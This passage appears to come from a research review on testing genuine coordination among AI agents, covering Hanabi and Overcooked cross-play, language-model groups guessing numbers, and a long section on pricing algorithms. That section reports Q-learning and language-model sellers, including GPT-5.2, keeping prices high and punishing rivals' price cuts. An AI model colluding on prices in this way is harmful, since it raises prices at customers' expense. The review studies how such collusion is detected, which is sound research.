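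In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with every combination of familiar or new partner and familiar or new goal locations. The two partners had to reach the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many layouts did well with new locations but worse with new partners, even in familiar locations. A clash of conventions is therefore a likelier explanation than trouble with the layout.

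### Five ways to change the partner

Researchers can remove an agent's partner, stop it moving, make it act at random, or replace it with a skilled stranger or a person. In each case the score can fall for reasons other than lost coordination:

| New partner | Other reasons for a fall | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half the labor is gone, and the agent may never have worked alone | Train an agent alone in the same kitchen |
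| Motionless body | As above, and the body may block the way | Train an agent alone with an obstacle in the same place |
| Random actions | The partner wastes or undoes useful work | Train an agent with the same random partner |
| Skilled stranger | The stranger creates unfamiliar situations | Check the stranger's own self-play score, and train the agent on a wider range of situations |
| Person | The person may be slow or inexperienced | Train an agent with a good model of that person |

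Suppose a pair of chefs scores 200. When we remove one, the other scores 40. An agent trained to work alone in the same kitchen scores 110, so the remaining chef could have reached about 110 without help. It probably fell 70 points short because its partner's absence confused it. A second chef adds the other 90 points, but part of that gain comes from having another worker, even one who doesn't cooperate.

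We can estimate how much a pair's score depends on shared habits by pairing one of its agents with a stranger. Suppose both agents score 200 with their usual partners but 120 with each other. If similar agents trained on a wider range of situations score 200 in self-play and 170 with strangers, about 50 of the 80 lost points come from unfamiliar situations, and the other 30 probably come from clashing conventions. This is only an estimate, because the extra training may also have changed the agents' conventions or missed some situations.

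Removing the partner can be uninformative if the task needs two agents. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, one chef can't serve soup alone, so the score falls to zero no matter how little the chefs adjust to each other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used a more suitable kitchen, Coordination Ring, and compared its teams with a person playing alone and with a person who had an expert human partner. A team that can't beat the solo player gains nothing from its second member.

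Motionless and random partners raise the same problem as the pendulum in the pursuit game, since a good teammate may be right to ignore them. A skilled but unfamiliar partner is a better test of coordination because it can still contribute to the task. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) discarded 11 of 22 versions of a training program whose agents scored too low in self-play, so that they would not mistake bad players for incompatible ones.

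People complicate the comparison because they adapt. Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and that people learned to move aside. The team's score may then recover even though the agent has learned nothing. To find out whether the person or the agent adapted, we could record the person's moves early and late in the game and test the agent with both recordings.

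Swapping the partner mid-game would test more directly whether an agent fails with a stranger because it relies on its usual partner's conventions or because it is confused by an unfamiliar situation. Just after the swap, the agent is still in a situation its usual partner helped create, so if it misreads the stranger's first signal, unfamiliar surroundings can't be the reason. Errors that appear only after the stranger has rearranged the kitchen are harder to interpret, since they could have either cause.

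### Results in 2025 and 2026

Separately trained agents can now play Hanabi together, in what is called cross-play, almost perfectly. Forkel and colleagues used an ordinary self-play method but gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their actions random during training. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. In two-player games, raising the bonus from a small value to a larger one increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In five-player games, a larger bonus and a slightly different network raised the cross-play score from 0.32 to 23.59.

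High cross-play scores show that agents are compatible, but not that they learned to adapt. Forkel and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. Two agents can then play well the first time they meet because they already play the same way. A population in which every agent had learned "on means cat" would also score perfectly.

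The method also fails in some games. If the penalty for revealing the pet is 8 points rather than 3, Alice should still reveal it, for a total of 2. But Bob acts so randomly during training that she can't rely on him, so she learns to end the game for a single point.

Most cross-play studies pair agents from different runs of the same program, whereas real strangers would come from different programs. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for agents trained with other-play in a game called Yokai. The agents scored 4.89 with unfamiliar partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with those from other versions. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one training method, and all the versions followed the same basic approach.

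Human-like partners remain harder to coordinate with. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games. The stand-ins scored 22.76 with each other. Off-belief learning, which trains an agent to read its partner's past moves as if they had been random, scored 21.04 with the stand-ins. Other-play scored 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the human players' conventions. These scores aren't comparable with Hu and colleagues' earlier results with people, because a team that made three mistakes scored zero in this study but kept its points in theirs.

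The other-play agent's median was 19, much higher than its mean, so it probably played many good games and quite a few disastrous ones. A clash of conventions would produce this pattern, since misreading one hint can lead a player to play the wrong card.

Zhang and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent in many kitchens with many partners, and also had it predict what would happen next. When paired with 73 human players in kitchens it had never trained in, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people and found that they generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which it attributes to people's varied experience of the game. It also counted collisions per delivery, which helps distinguish a slow partner from a badly coordinated team, because slowness alone need not cause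 collisions.

Language models can fail in the same way as the two pairs in the cat-and-dog game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of the game in which a safe choice guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean cat, GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each called its own interpretation natural or usual. Two much smaller models chose the safe option. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

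GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It took the safe option in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The light therefore gave the partner no information about the animal, so even a copy that followed it faithfully could do no better than guess.

### Human teams have private conventions too

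Human teams also rely on private conventions, so one might argue that none of this counts against cooperation in machines. All the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected followed the H-Group conventions, a shared set of strategies that a newcomer would have to learn. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience did worse than two AI agents when paired with a range of strangers. These people did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts, although the number of games was small. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies after games.

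A lower score with strangers doesn't make the original teamwork any less real. Two experts who understand each other's hints are coordinating, even if a beginner wouldn't understand them. The usual reply is that people can form new conventions when the old ones fail. Experts can explain a hint after the game, and the human players in Carroll and colleagues' study worked out an agent's habits while playing. It is therefore more informative to compare an agent's first game with a new partner to their hundredth.

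Some agents do adjust to their partners during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trained an agent to judge what type of teammate it has and respond accordingly. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that switches between ready-made responses as it infers its partner's intentions. Both report better results with new partners in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues' agent predicted its partner's movements well above chance throughout a game, and people rated it the most adaptable of the agents they played with.

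Choosing among responses learned in training is easier than agreeing on a new code. Gessler and colleagues built two kitchens to test the harder task. Agents in these kitchens find out whether each delivery was correct and could use this feedback to settle on a signal. None of the four methods tested did well. The best average score with strangers was 23 points, in a kitchen where self-play agents scored 194 when paired with themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even agents designed to play with strangers struggle to adapt to them. Hayler and colleagues found that giving language models a shared written rule against arbitrary conventions made them choose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game, but also stopped them from forming useful conventions in games that allowed them.

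These results provide little evidence about how many games an agent needs to adapt. An agent may average a high score with strangers because it learns quickly or because its way of playing suits most partners from the start. Many experiments also give each pair little time together. In the human study in *CooT* (2025), for example, each person played seven games with seven different agents in each kitchen. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) argues for studying adaptation over a few games separately from play with a stranger.

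The cat-and-dog game shows when such learning would pay. Suppose Alice keeps her code, and Bob reverses his after one wrong guess. With a random stranger, he has a 50% chance of starting with the right code. Over n rounds, the pair averages

½ × 10n + ½ × (10n − 20) = 10n − 10

points, while always revealing the pet earns 7n. Learning is better from the fourth round on. But if Alice also reverses her code after every failure, the two will go on misunderstanding each other forever. If each instead reverses with probability ½, there is a 50% chance after every failure that exactly one of them does, and they will agree from then on. An experimenter could run this test on any pair of trained agents and count the failures before they agree.

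## Pricing algorithms and the difference between genuine and spurious collusion

Two sellers in the same market can cooperate at their customers' expense. If both charge a high price, each earns more than if they compete, although either could earn still more, at least briefly, by undercutting the other. When two pricing algorithms both keep their prices high, each may be doing so because the other would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Alternatively, each may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn it more, in which case they are not cooperating.

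Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuine collusion if sellers don't cut them because rivals would retaliate, and spurious collusion if sellers are missing a chance to earn more. We can test for genuine collusion by checking whether a price cut brings retaliation and whether the retaliation makes the cut unprofitable. They describe algorithms as anticipating retaliation, but this test doesn't require us to decide what an algorithm anticipates.

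### A forced price cut

The standard test comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their two sellers learned by Q-learning, like Tsutsui and colleagues' predators, but with a table of estimates instead of a neural network, and each was rewarded with its own profit. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it had to learn what to do after each of 225 possible pairs. At first the sellers chose prices at random, but they did so less often as training went on.

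Each unit costs 1 to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ],

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither, and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. Sellers who each maximize their current profit will both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. The trained sellers gained about 85% of the difference.

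After training, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, let the other follow its learned policy, and then let both do so. In nearly a fifth of the pairs that settled on a common price, that price was 1.78. Here is the average path for those pairs after a forced cut to 1.58, with profits worked out from the formula:

| Period | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit |
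|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |
| Usually 5 to 7 periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

The forced seller gains about 0.03 in the period of the cut, loses about 0.07 in the next, and keeps losing until prices recover. Once all later periods are counted, each weighted at 95% of the one before, the cut lowers the seller's profit by about 3%. Across all 1,000 trained pairs, a cut to the price with the best immediate profit was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

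This is contingent responding, observed under much better control than is possible in a forest. The experimenters kept demand the same and changed only the partner's price. Even a small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, brought the rival down to the same 1.54. Calvano and colleagues argue that such overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance.

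### Sellers that cannot punish

A seller with no memory can't retaliate because it has no record of what its rival charged, and retaliation can't deter a seller that gives no weight to future profits. If either kind still charges high prices, the collusion must be spurious. In the 2020 market, both kinds earned only modestly more than competitive profits, which suggests that the other sellers' high prices were not just a failure to learn.

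The 2023 study shows that this result depends on how the sellers explore. Calvano and colleagues used a simpler market in which the goods are identical, each unit costs 1, and every customer buys from the cheaper seller as long as the price is below 2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared two ways of exploring. In one, sellers tried prices at random, as in 2020. In the other, sellers never chose at random, but they started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. Whenever such a seller tries a price, it earns less than it estimated, lowers the estimate, and moves on to another price with a higher estimate.

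The sellers without memory almost always ended up at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored randomly, but they settled at prices well above cost when they started with optimistic values. The results were similar for sellers that remembered the last prices but gave almost no weight to the future. Patient sellers with memory can genuinely collude, and with random exploration they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits.

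Optimistic sellers can undervalue a price if they test it at a bad time. Suppose a seller tries 1.20 a few times while its rival is charging 1.10. It sells nothing and lowers its estimate of what 1.20 earns. Later the rival moves up to 1.80, and 1.20 would win every customer. But the seller's estimate for 1.20 is still low, and without random exploration it has no reason to try that price again.

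Forcing a seller to cut its price distinguished these cases, which prices alone would not have done. The patient sellers that had explored at random punished the cut, while the optimistic sellers without memory or without concern for the future did not.

### Estimates that move together

Learning can link sellers that ignore each other, much as a shared prey can link hunters. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how with a small game. Alice and Bob each have $2, which they can keep or pay into a pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.8, and they split it equally. If both pay in, each ends up with $3.60. If neither does, each has $2. If only one pays in, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money therefore earns 20 cents more, whatever the other player does.

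Two Q-learners without memory nevertheless pay in most of the time. Each has one estimate for paying in and one for keeping, and updates only the estimate for what it has just done. They go through a cycle:

1. While both pay in, each sometimes tries keeping at random and earns $3.80, so its estimate for keeping rises until it is the higher of the two.
2. One of them switches to keeping. The other now gets only $1.80 for paying in, and soon switches too.
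3. Both keep and earn $2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for paying in hardly change, because they now seldom pay in.
4. Paying in looks better again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but their estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time, because each player's earnings depend on what both do. The errors persist only if exploration is limited. In a simplified version where both start with the same estimates and the pool grows by a factor g, cooperation can last only if the share of random choices is below

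1 − √((2 − g)/g),

which is two-thirds for g = 1.8 and about 18% for g = 1.2. The coupling also disappears if a learner updates all its estimates at the same speed.

Alice has no rule for answering a defection. Bob's choices affect her behavior only gradually, by changing her earnings and so her estimates. If we stopped the learning, she would, no matter what Bob did, keep doing what she currently preferred, apart from random choices. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent has learned to respond to its partner should therefore switch off learning before changing the partner's behavior. Otherwise, new learning could look like a response the agent already had.

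### Sellers that punish themselves

In the worked path above, the forced seller lowered its price further, from 1.58 to 1.55, as soon as it regained control. Its rival's last observed price was still 1.78, so the seller must have been reacting to its own cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a blog post about the 2020 study, Calvano and Calzolari called this behavior "a distinctive sign of genuine collusion".

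Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found the same sign in sellers that could not see each other's prices. He used a similar market with five possible prices and let each seller remember only its own last price. Over 100 simulations, the sellers settled on prices closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival could not see the cut and did not respond. But the forced seller cut its price again in the next period, earned less for a while, and then raised its price again.

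The seller punished itself for undercutting, which kept it from learning that undercutting is profitable. Suppose it earns 10 per period at the high price and 12 when it undercuts. After an undercut, its policy lowers the price again, which earns 6, and then returns to the high price. One undercut therefore earns 12 + 6 = 18 over two periods, compared with 20 for staying at the high price, so undercutting appears unprofitable. Undercutting twice in a row would earn 24, but the seller can discover this only by undercutting again in the period when its policy calls for the lower price. If it explores once in a thousand periods, it will explore twice in a row only about once in a million.

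Courthoud points out that this fits a common definition of collusion, a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. By the 2023 distinction it is spurious, because no rival retaliates and the seller is missing a chance to earn more. An observer who saw only that prices fell after the cut and then recovered, and that the seller that cut its price lost money, would mistake this for genuine collusion. To test for contingent responding, we have to look at the seller whose price was not forced.

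Courthoud also proposes a way to detect collusion by retraining. He held one seller's policy fixed and reset the other's exploration, so that it began trying prices at random again and learned a new policy. The retrained seller learned to earn more, whether or not the sellers could see each other's prices. As a control, he had the rival always charge the competitive price, and retraining then changed nothing.

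The retraining test can show that a rival's policy is exploitable, but not that two sellers cooperate. A seller that always charged 1.90, whatever its rivals did, would also be easy to exploit. And the test would classify two sellers as competitive if their threats of retaliation made every deviation unprofitable. So a gain from retraining is, if anything, evidence against the high prices being sustained by effective retaliation.

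Courthoud acknowledges that regulators could hardly make firms retrain their software while all their competitors left theirs unchanged, so he tried retraining a seller on records of its own recent experience. When sellers could see each other's prices, the new policy was more competitive but did not earn significantly more, perhaps because it fitted the records too closely.

### Retaliation that doesn't protect the price

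Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) re-examined the forced-defection test itself in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market, switched off learning and repeated the test. They reproduced the original result, with the rival lowering its price after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs.

They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs. This is odd behavior for a cartel, since a seller that raises its price only sends customers to its rival. But it doesn't rule out punishment. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023 that some textbook strategies punish any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, and they regard such collusion as genuine but puzzling.

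The return to high prices is weak evidence of cooperation. Because both sellers follow fixed policies and there are only 225 possible pairs of prices, they must eventually repeat some price or cycle of prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, there was only one such ending, and the sellers reached it from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. Even sellers with tables full of random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took nearly three times as long. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that 92% of their pairs reached their usual prices from any starting point, and took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. However, the result is also consistent with fixed policies that have only one possible ending.

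A better test is whether the retaliation makes cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a seller forced to cut its price once before returning to its old policy lost money in 92% of pairs. But they also found that more sophisticated cheating could be profitable. They calculated the best possible plan against each rival's fixed policy. This plan, which could involve cutting repeatedly or timing the cuts to the rival's reaction, raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their policies had stabilized, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%.

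This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half the pairs were playing best responses to each other at their usual prices, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check changed only one price at a time. However, the 2020 paper describes comparing each policy with the best response to the rival's policy, which may be the same calculation they made. If so, the difference must have another source, such as the training.

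They also swapped partners between pairs. Prices had been about 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and after the swap they fell to 13%. As with Hanabi players, the drop shows how much the sellers depended on a familiar partner, but not that they had never adjusted to one another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the high price a convention that the pair keeps, which seems right.

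Contingent responding therefore remains a good test of whether one agent adjusts to another, as long as we measure the partner's response with learning switched off. But it can't show that this adjustment sustains the joint result. To show that, we also need to know how much the best deviation would earn.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, but language models can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pairs of GPT-4 sellers soon charged more than the competitive price. The sellers had instructions to maximize long-run profit and no instruction to collude. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

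Fish and colleagues found in their recorded prices that a seller tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. They also reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This shows that what a seller writes in its plan affects what it charges. They did not force a price cut, so the experiment doesn't show what the seller would do if its rival undercut it.

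Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran that test on language models. They copied a running market, including the sellers' notes and the future random numbers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. They also allowed for the price cut a seller would make without trying to punish its rival, because lowering its price somewhat when the rival does maximizes its profit in the current period. If the forced cut is 0.18, such a seller might lower its price by about 0.07.

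GPT-5.2 lowered its price by the full 0.18, on average. It was the only one of nine models that punished a price cut without special training or instructions to do so. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had taken one price pattern as a sign of punishment, but Tran and Yu also found it in a model they had told to consider only the current period, so the pattern is poor evidence of retaliation. Talk of price wars is also poor evidence, because several models wrote about price wars without ever waging one.

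The clearest comparison comes from small models that Tran and Yu trained themselves. They trained one against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept cheating. They then paired each model with a copy of itself:

| Trained against | Profit, relative to competing | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies its last price | 1.50 times | none | yes |
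| A rival that cheats | 1.49 times | full match | no |

The first pair had learned to keep prices high to avoid a punishment that neither copy would carry out, while the second pair did punish price cuts. The two pairs had nearly the same prices and profits, so only the forced cut could distinguish them. The result in the second row was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and even in those, a price cut of up to 5% was profitable.

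Other recent work provides more evidence about which sellers set the price than about what keeps it high. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares the prices and profits of GPT-4o sellers under different instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model kept the price high and a smaller one followed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies. Markets of four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and markets of four Gemini sellers captured 72%. DeepSeek sellers captured 24% and GPT sellers none.

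When Lee mixed the models, Gemini tended to set the highest price, and DeepSeek made the most profit by charging slightly less. This resembles price leadership, but each model may just be pricing as it usually does. Lee examined how sellers reacted to price cuts that arose during play and found that, once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Forcing Gemini to change its price, while changing nothing else, would show whether the other models were following it.

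## Groups of language models guessing a number together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of language-model agents that could not exchange messages or, unlike pricing agents, see each other's choices. Each of ten agents picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. After every round, all the agents got the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". They didn't know how many others were playing. Psychologists had already tested people on this game, which they call group binary search.

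Suppose the target is 83 and all ten agents search the same way, halving the remaining range each time. They guess 25, 12, 6, 9, 7 and then 8, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90, 70 and 80. Now they are stuck, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. They could reach 83 if seven agents said 8 and three said 9. Since the agents have to guess differently, the game seems like a good place to find complementary roles.

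But they could also differ by luck. If each agent tosses a coin between 8 and 9, the chance that exactly three say 9 is 120/1,024, or about 12% per round. The chance of succeeding at least once in ten rounds is then 71%, even though no agent has adjusted to the others. Riedl's preliminary runs, 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, fit this explanation. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

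### Personas and an instruction to think about the others

In the main experiment, 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third version kept the personas and told agents to consider, as a secondary approach, what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing and how to complement them.

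GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three. Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and set of instructions:

| Success rate | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

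Each cell had 100 groups, so gaps of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Personas probably helped Gemini and Qwen3. The instruction to think about the others, the only one that calls for coordination, did not clearly help any model. Three of the four did slightly or somewhat worse with it.

Qwen3 agents also needed an extra instruction. They got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback no longer fitted a simple search, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. This instruction may itself have helped the groups, since an agent that repeats its guess makes the total easier for the others to correct.

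### Information that only two agents together carry

Riedl's main claim is about the structure of the groups' behavior, and in particular about synergy, the information that two agents carry only jointly. The standard illustration is the exclusive-or rule, under which the outcome is 1 if the two agents do different things and 0 if they do the same:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
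| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, knowing what one agent did leaves the outcome at 50:50, but knowing what both did tells us the outcome. Each agent's action alone carries zero bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry one bit, all of it synergy. If instead both agents always did the same thing and the outcome copied them, either action alone would give us the whole bit, and the information would be redundant.

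Most cases are mixed. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the sources reduces our uncertainty about the target.

To apply this to the game, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess (8.3 if the target is 83), then labeled the lower half of the results "low" and the upper half "high". For each pair of agents, X₁ and X₂ are the two agents' current labels, and Y is their pair of labels in the next round. The group's score, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, is the median synergy across all 45 pairs of its ten agents.

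By this measure, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups had significant synergy, but only 18% of groups told to think about the others did. If synergy shows coordination, the prompt meant to encourage coordination made it less common.

A second measure covers the whole group. With Vₜ for the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ for agent k's guess, it is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of what the individual guesses each predict. Only about 3.5% of groups were significant on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that combined all the groups was still highly significant, so many groups may each have departed slightly from the baseline.

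Riedl's main evidence for the third prompt is that only in groups given that prompt, the current guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error better than the baseline (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But this measure counts redundant information as well as synergy, and the trios predicted hardly better than the best pair within them. The measure also doesn't track success across models. It was significant for the small Llama model, which rarely solved the game, but not for Qwen3, which solved it more than half the time.

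### Swapping guesses and shifting rounds

Estimates of synergy from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl compared each group with scrambled copies of its own data. One kind of scramble swaps guesses between agents within a round, which breaks the link between an agent and its behavior. The other shifts agents in time relative to each other. Here is what each does to two agents whose guesses always add up to 17:

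| | Agent A | Agent B | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 17, 17, 17, 17 |
| Guesses swapped in rounds 1 and 4 | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 8, 8 | 17, 17, 17, 17 |
| Agent B shifted by one round | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 18, 16, 18, 16 |

Swapping keeps every total but removes each agent's own pattern. If the real group has higher synergy than the swapped copies, the agents are not interchangeable. Shifting leaves each agent's pattern intact but removes the match between the two agents. If synergy falls after shifting, the original synergy can't have come only from each agent's own pattern, such as a habit of alternating between two numbers.

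It is unclear which time scramble Riedl used. The main text describes shifting each agent separately, as in the table, but the appendix describes cutting the game into short blocks of rounds and reordering the blocks for all agents at once. The second procedure keeps agents aligned within each block. It tests whether the order of rounds matters over longer stretches, and gives weaker evidence against the idea that each agent was following its own rhythm.

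### Agents that keep their differences

Riedl tested for stable differences between agents by fitting three statistical models to each group's guesses. The first allows only for round-to-round changes shared by all agents. The second adds an average for each agent, and the third adds a trend for each agent. If the second fits significantly better than the first, some agents consistently guess higher than others. If the third fits significantly better than the second, some agents' guesses change faster than others'. A group counted as differentiated if either comparison was significant, which would happen by chance in at most about 10% of groups.

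GPT-4.1 groups were differentiated more often with personas than with plain instructions, and most often with the third prompt. In the other models, 64% to 89% of groups were already differentiated under plain instructions. This is weak evidence of teamwork, because 86% of the small Llama model's groups were differentiated under plain instructions but only 11% succeeded. An agent sees its own past guesses but not the others', so a random difference in an early round can last for the rest of the game. Riedl attributes the differences in groups given plain instructions to such noise and drift.

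Personas could just as easily create lasting differences between agents that don't adjust to each other. A cautious character may round down and a bold one may round up, whatever the rest of the group does. A stable position may be only a habit, as it may be for the lionesses in Etosha. Which characters were in a group had no detectable effect on its success, so Riedl thinks what matters is having some persona at all.

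### When alignment and complementarity occur together

Riedl also asked whether synergy helps groups win. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns, so he measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups finished in fewer than ten rounds, and he reweighted the remaining groups to compensate.

The product of redundancy and synergy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did by itself. Each extra unit of the product multiplies the odds of success by about 1.27 (e^0.24), which would raise a group's chance from 50% to 56%. Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on the same goal and synergy as complementary contributions, and concludes that groups need both. This makes sense for the target of 83, where all the agents have to get close to 8.3 and then split between 8 and 9.

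The result is still a correlation. In a further analysis, the evidence that the third prompt raised success by raising synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The prompt also did not significantly raise success overall, so there was no clear gain for synergy to explain.

### Feedback that reaches everyone

The feedback here plays much the same role as the prey in a hunt. All the agents react to the same message, so it is a common cause of their choices, and it is also the only way one agent's choice can affect another's.

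A small calculation shows that this can produce synergy between agents with no notion of a partner. Two agents each guess 4 or 6, and the target sum is 11, so the feedback is "too high" only when both guess 6. Each agent's fixed rule is to guess 4 after "too high" and 6 after "too low", but it randomly does the opposite 20% of the time. Over a long game, their two current guesses together carry about 0.45 bits of information about their next two guesses. Either guess alone carries about 0.23 bits. Under Riedl's method, those 0.23 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.22 are synergy.

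Shifting one of these agents in time would reduce the synergy, since it would separate the agent from the feedback it was reacting to. Swapping guesses would make no difference, because the agents follow the same rule. But if they had different fixed habits, such as one being more reluctant to change its guess, swapping would make a difference, and the pair could pass both tests.

Each agent responds to the others because their guesses affect the feedback it receives, much as two heaters with separate thermostats respond to each other when they share a room. An agent can do this without choosing its guess to complement what the others are doing.

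To control for this problem, Riedl simulated agents that search by halving the range and ignore each other, then removed the behavior they would have produced from the real data. When he sorted guesses into three classes instead of two, only groups with the third prompt had synergy beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups had synergy and the groups with the third prompt did not (p = 0.991). Riedl considers the simulated baseline the stricter test, which seems fair, but the simulated agents were identical and never acted at random. A better baseline would give them the real agents' randomness and some fixed habits that differ from agent to agent.

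Riedl and Rosas (2026) address some of these problems in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They say researchers should show that synergy comes from interaction and not from shared cues, an agent's own momentum or too little data. They also warn that synergy in recorded behavior differs from synergy under intervention. Riedl's own 2025 experiment is one of their main examples, so the paper is not an independent check on it.

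Riedl and Rosas's own examples show how much the result depends on the choice of method. With one definition, they calculate 0.31 bits of synergy for two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 only if both land heads. The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives 0.5 bits for the same coins.

The paper presents the random assignment of prompts as causal evidence. This is good evidence that the prompts changed the groups' behavior, but a prompt can do that by changing each agent separately. Measuring the agents' guesses one round apart doesn't rule this out either, because a common cause can also affect guesses in different rounds.

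An experimenter could test a single agent by editing its history. In one version, the group's total was too low when the agent guessed 8 and too high when it guessed 9. In the other, the agent guessed 8 in two rounds, and the total was too low in the first and too high in the second, which can happen only if the others changed their guesses. An agent that takes the others into account might repeat its guess in the second case to let the total settle. Some of the Qwen3 agents wrote that the other guesses might have changed, but this doesn't show that they acted on that possibility.

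### People playing the same game

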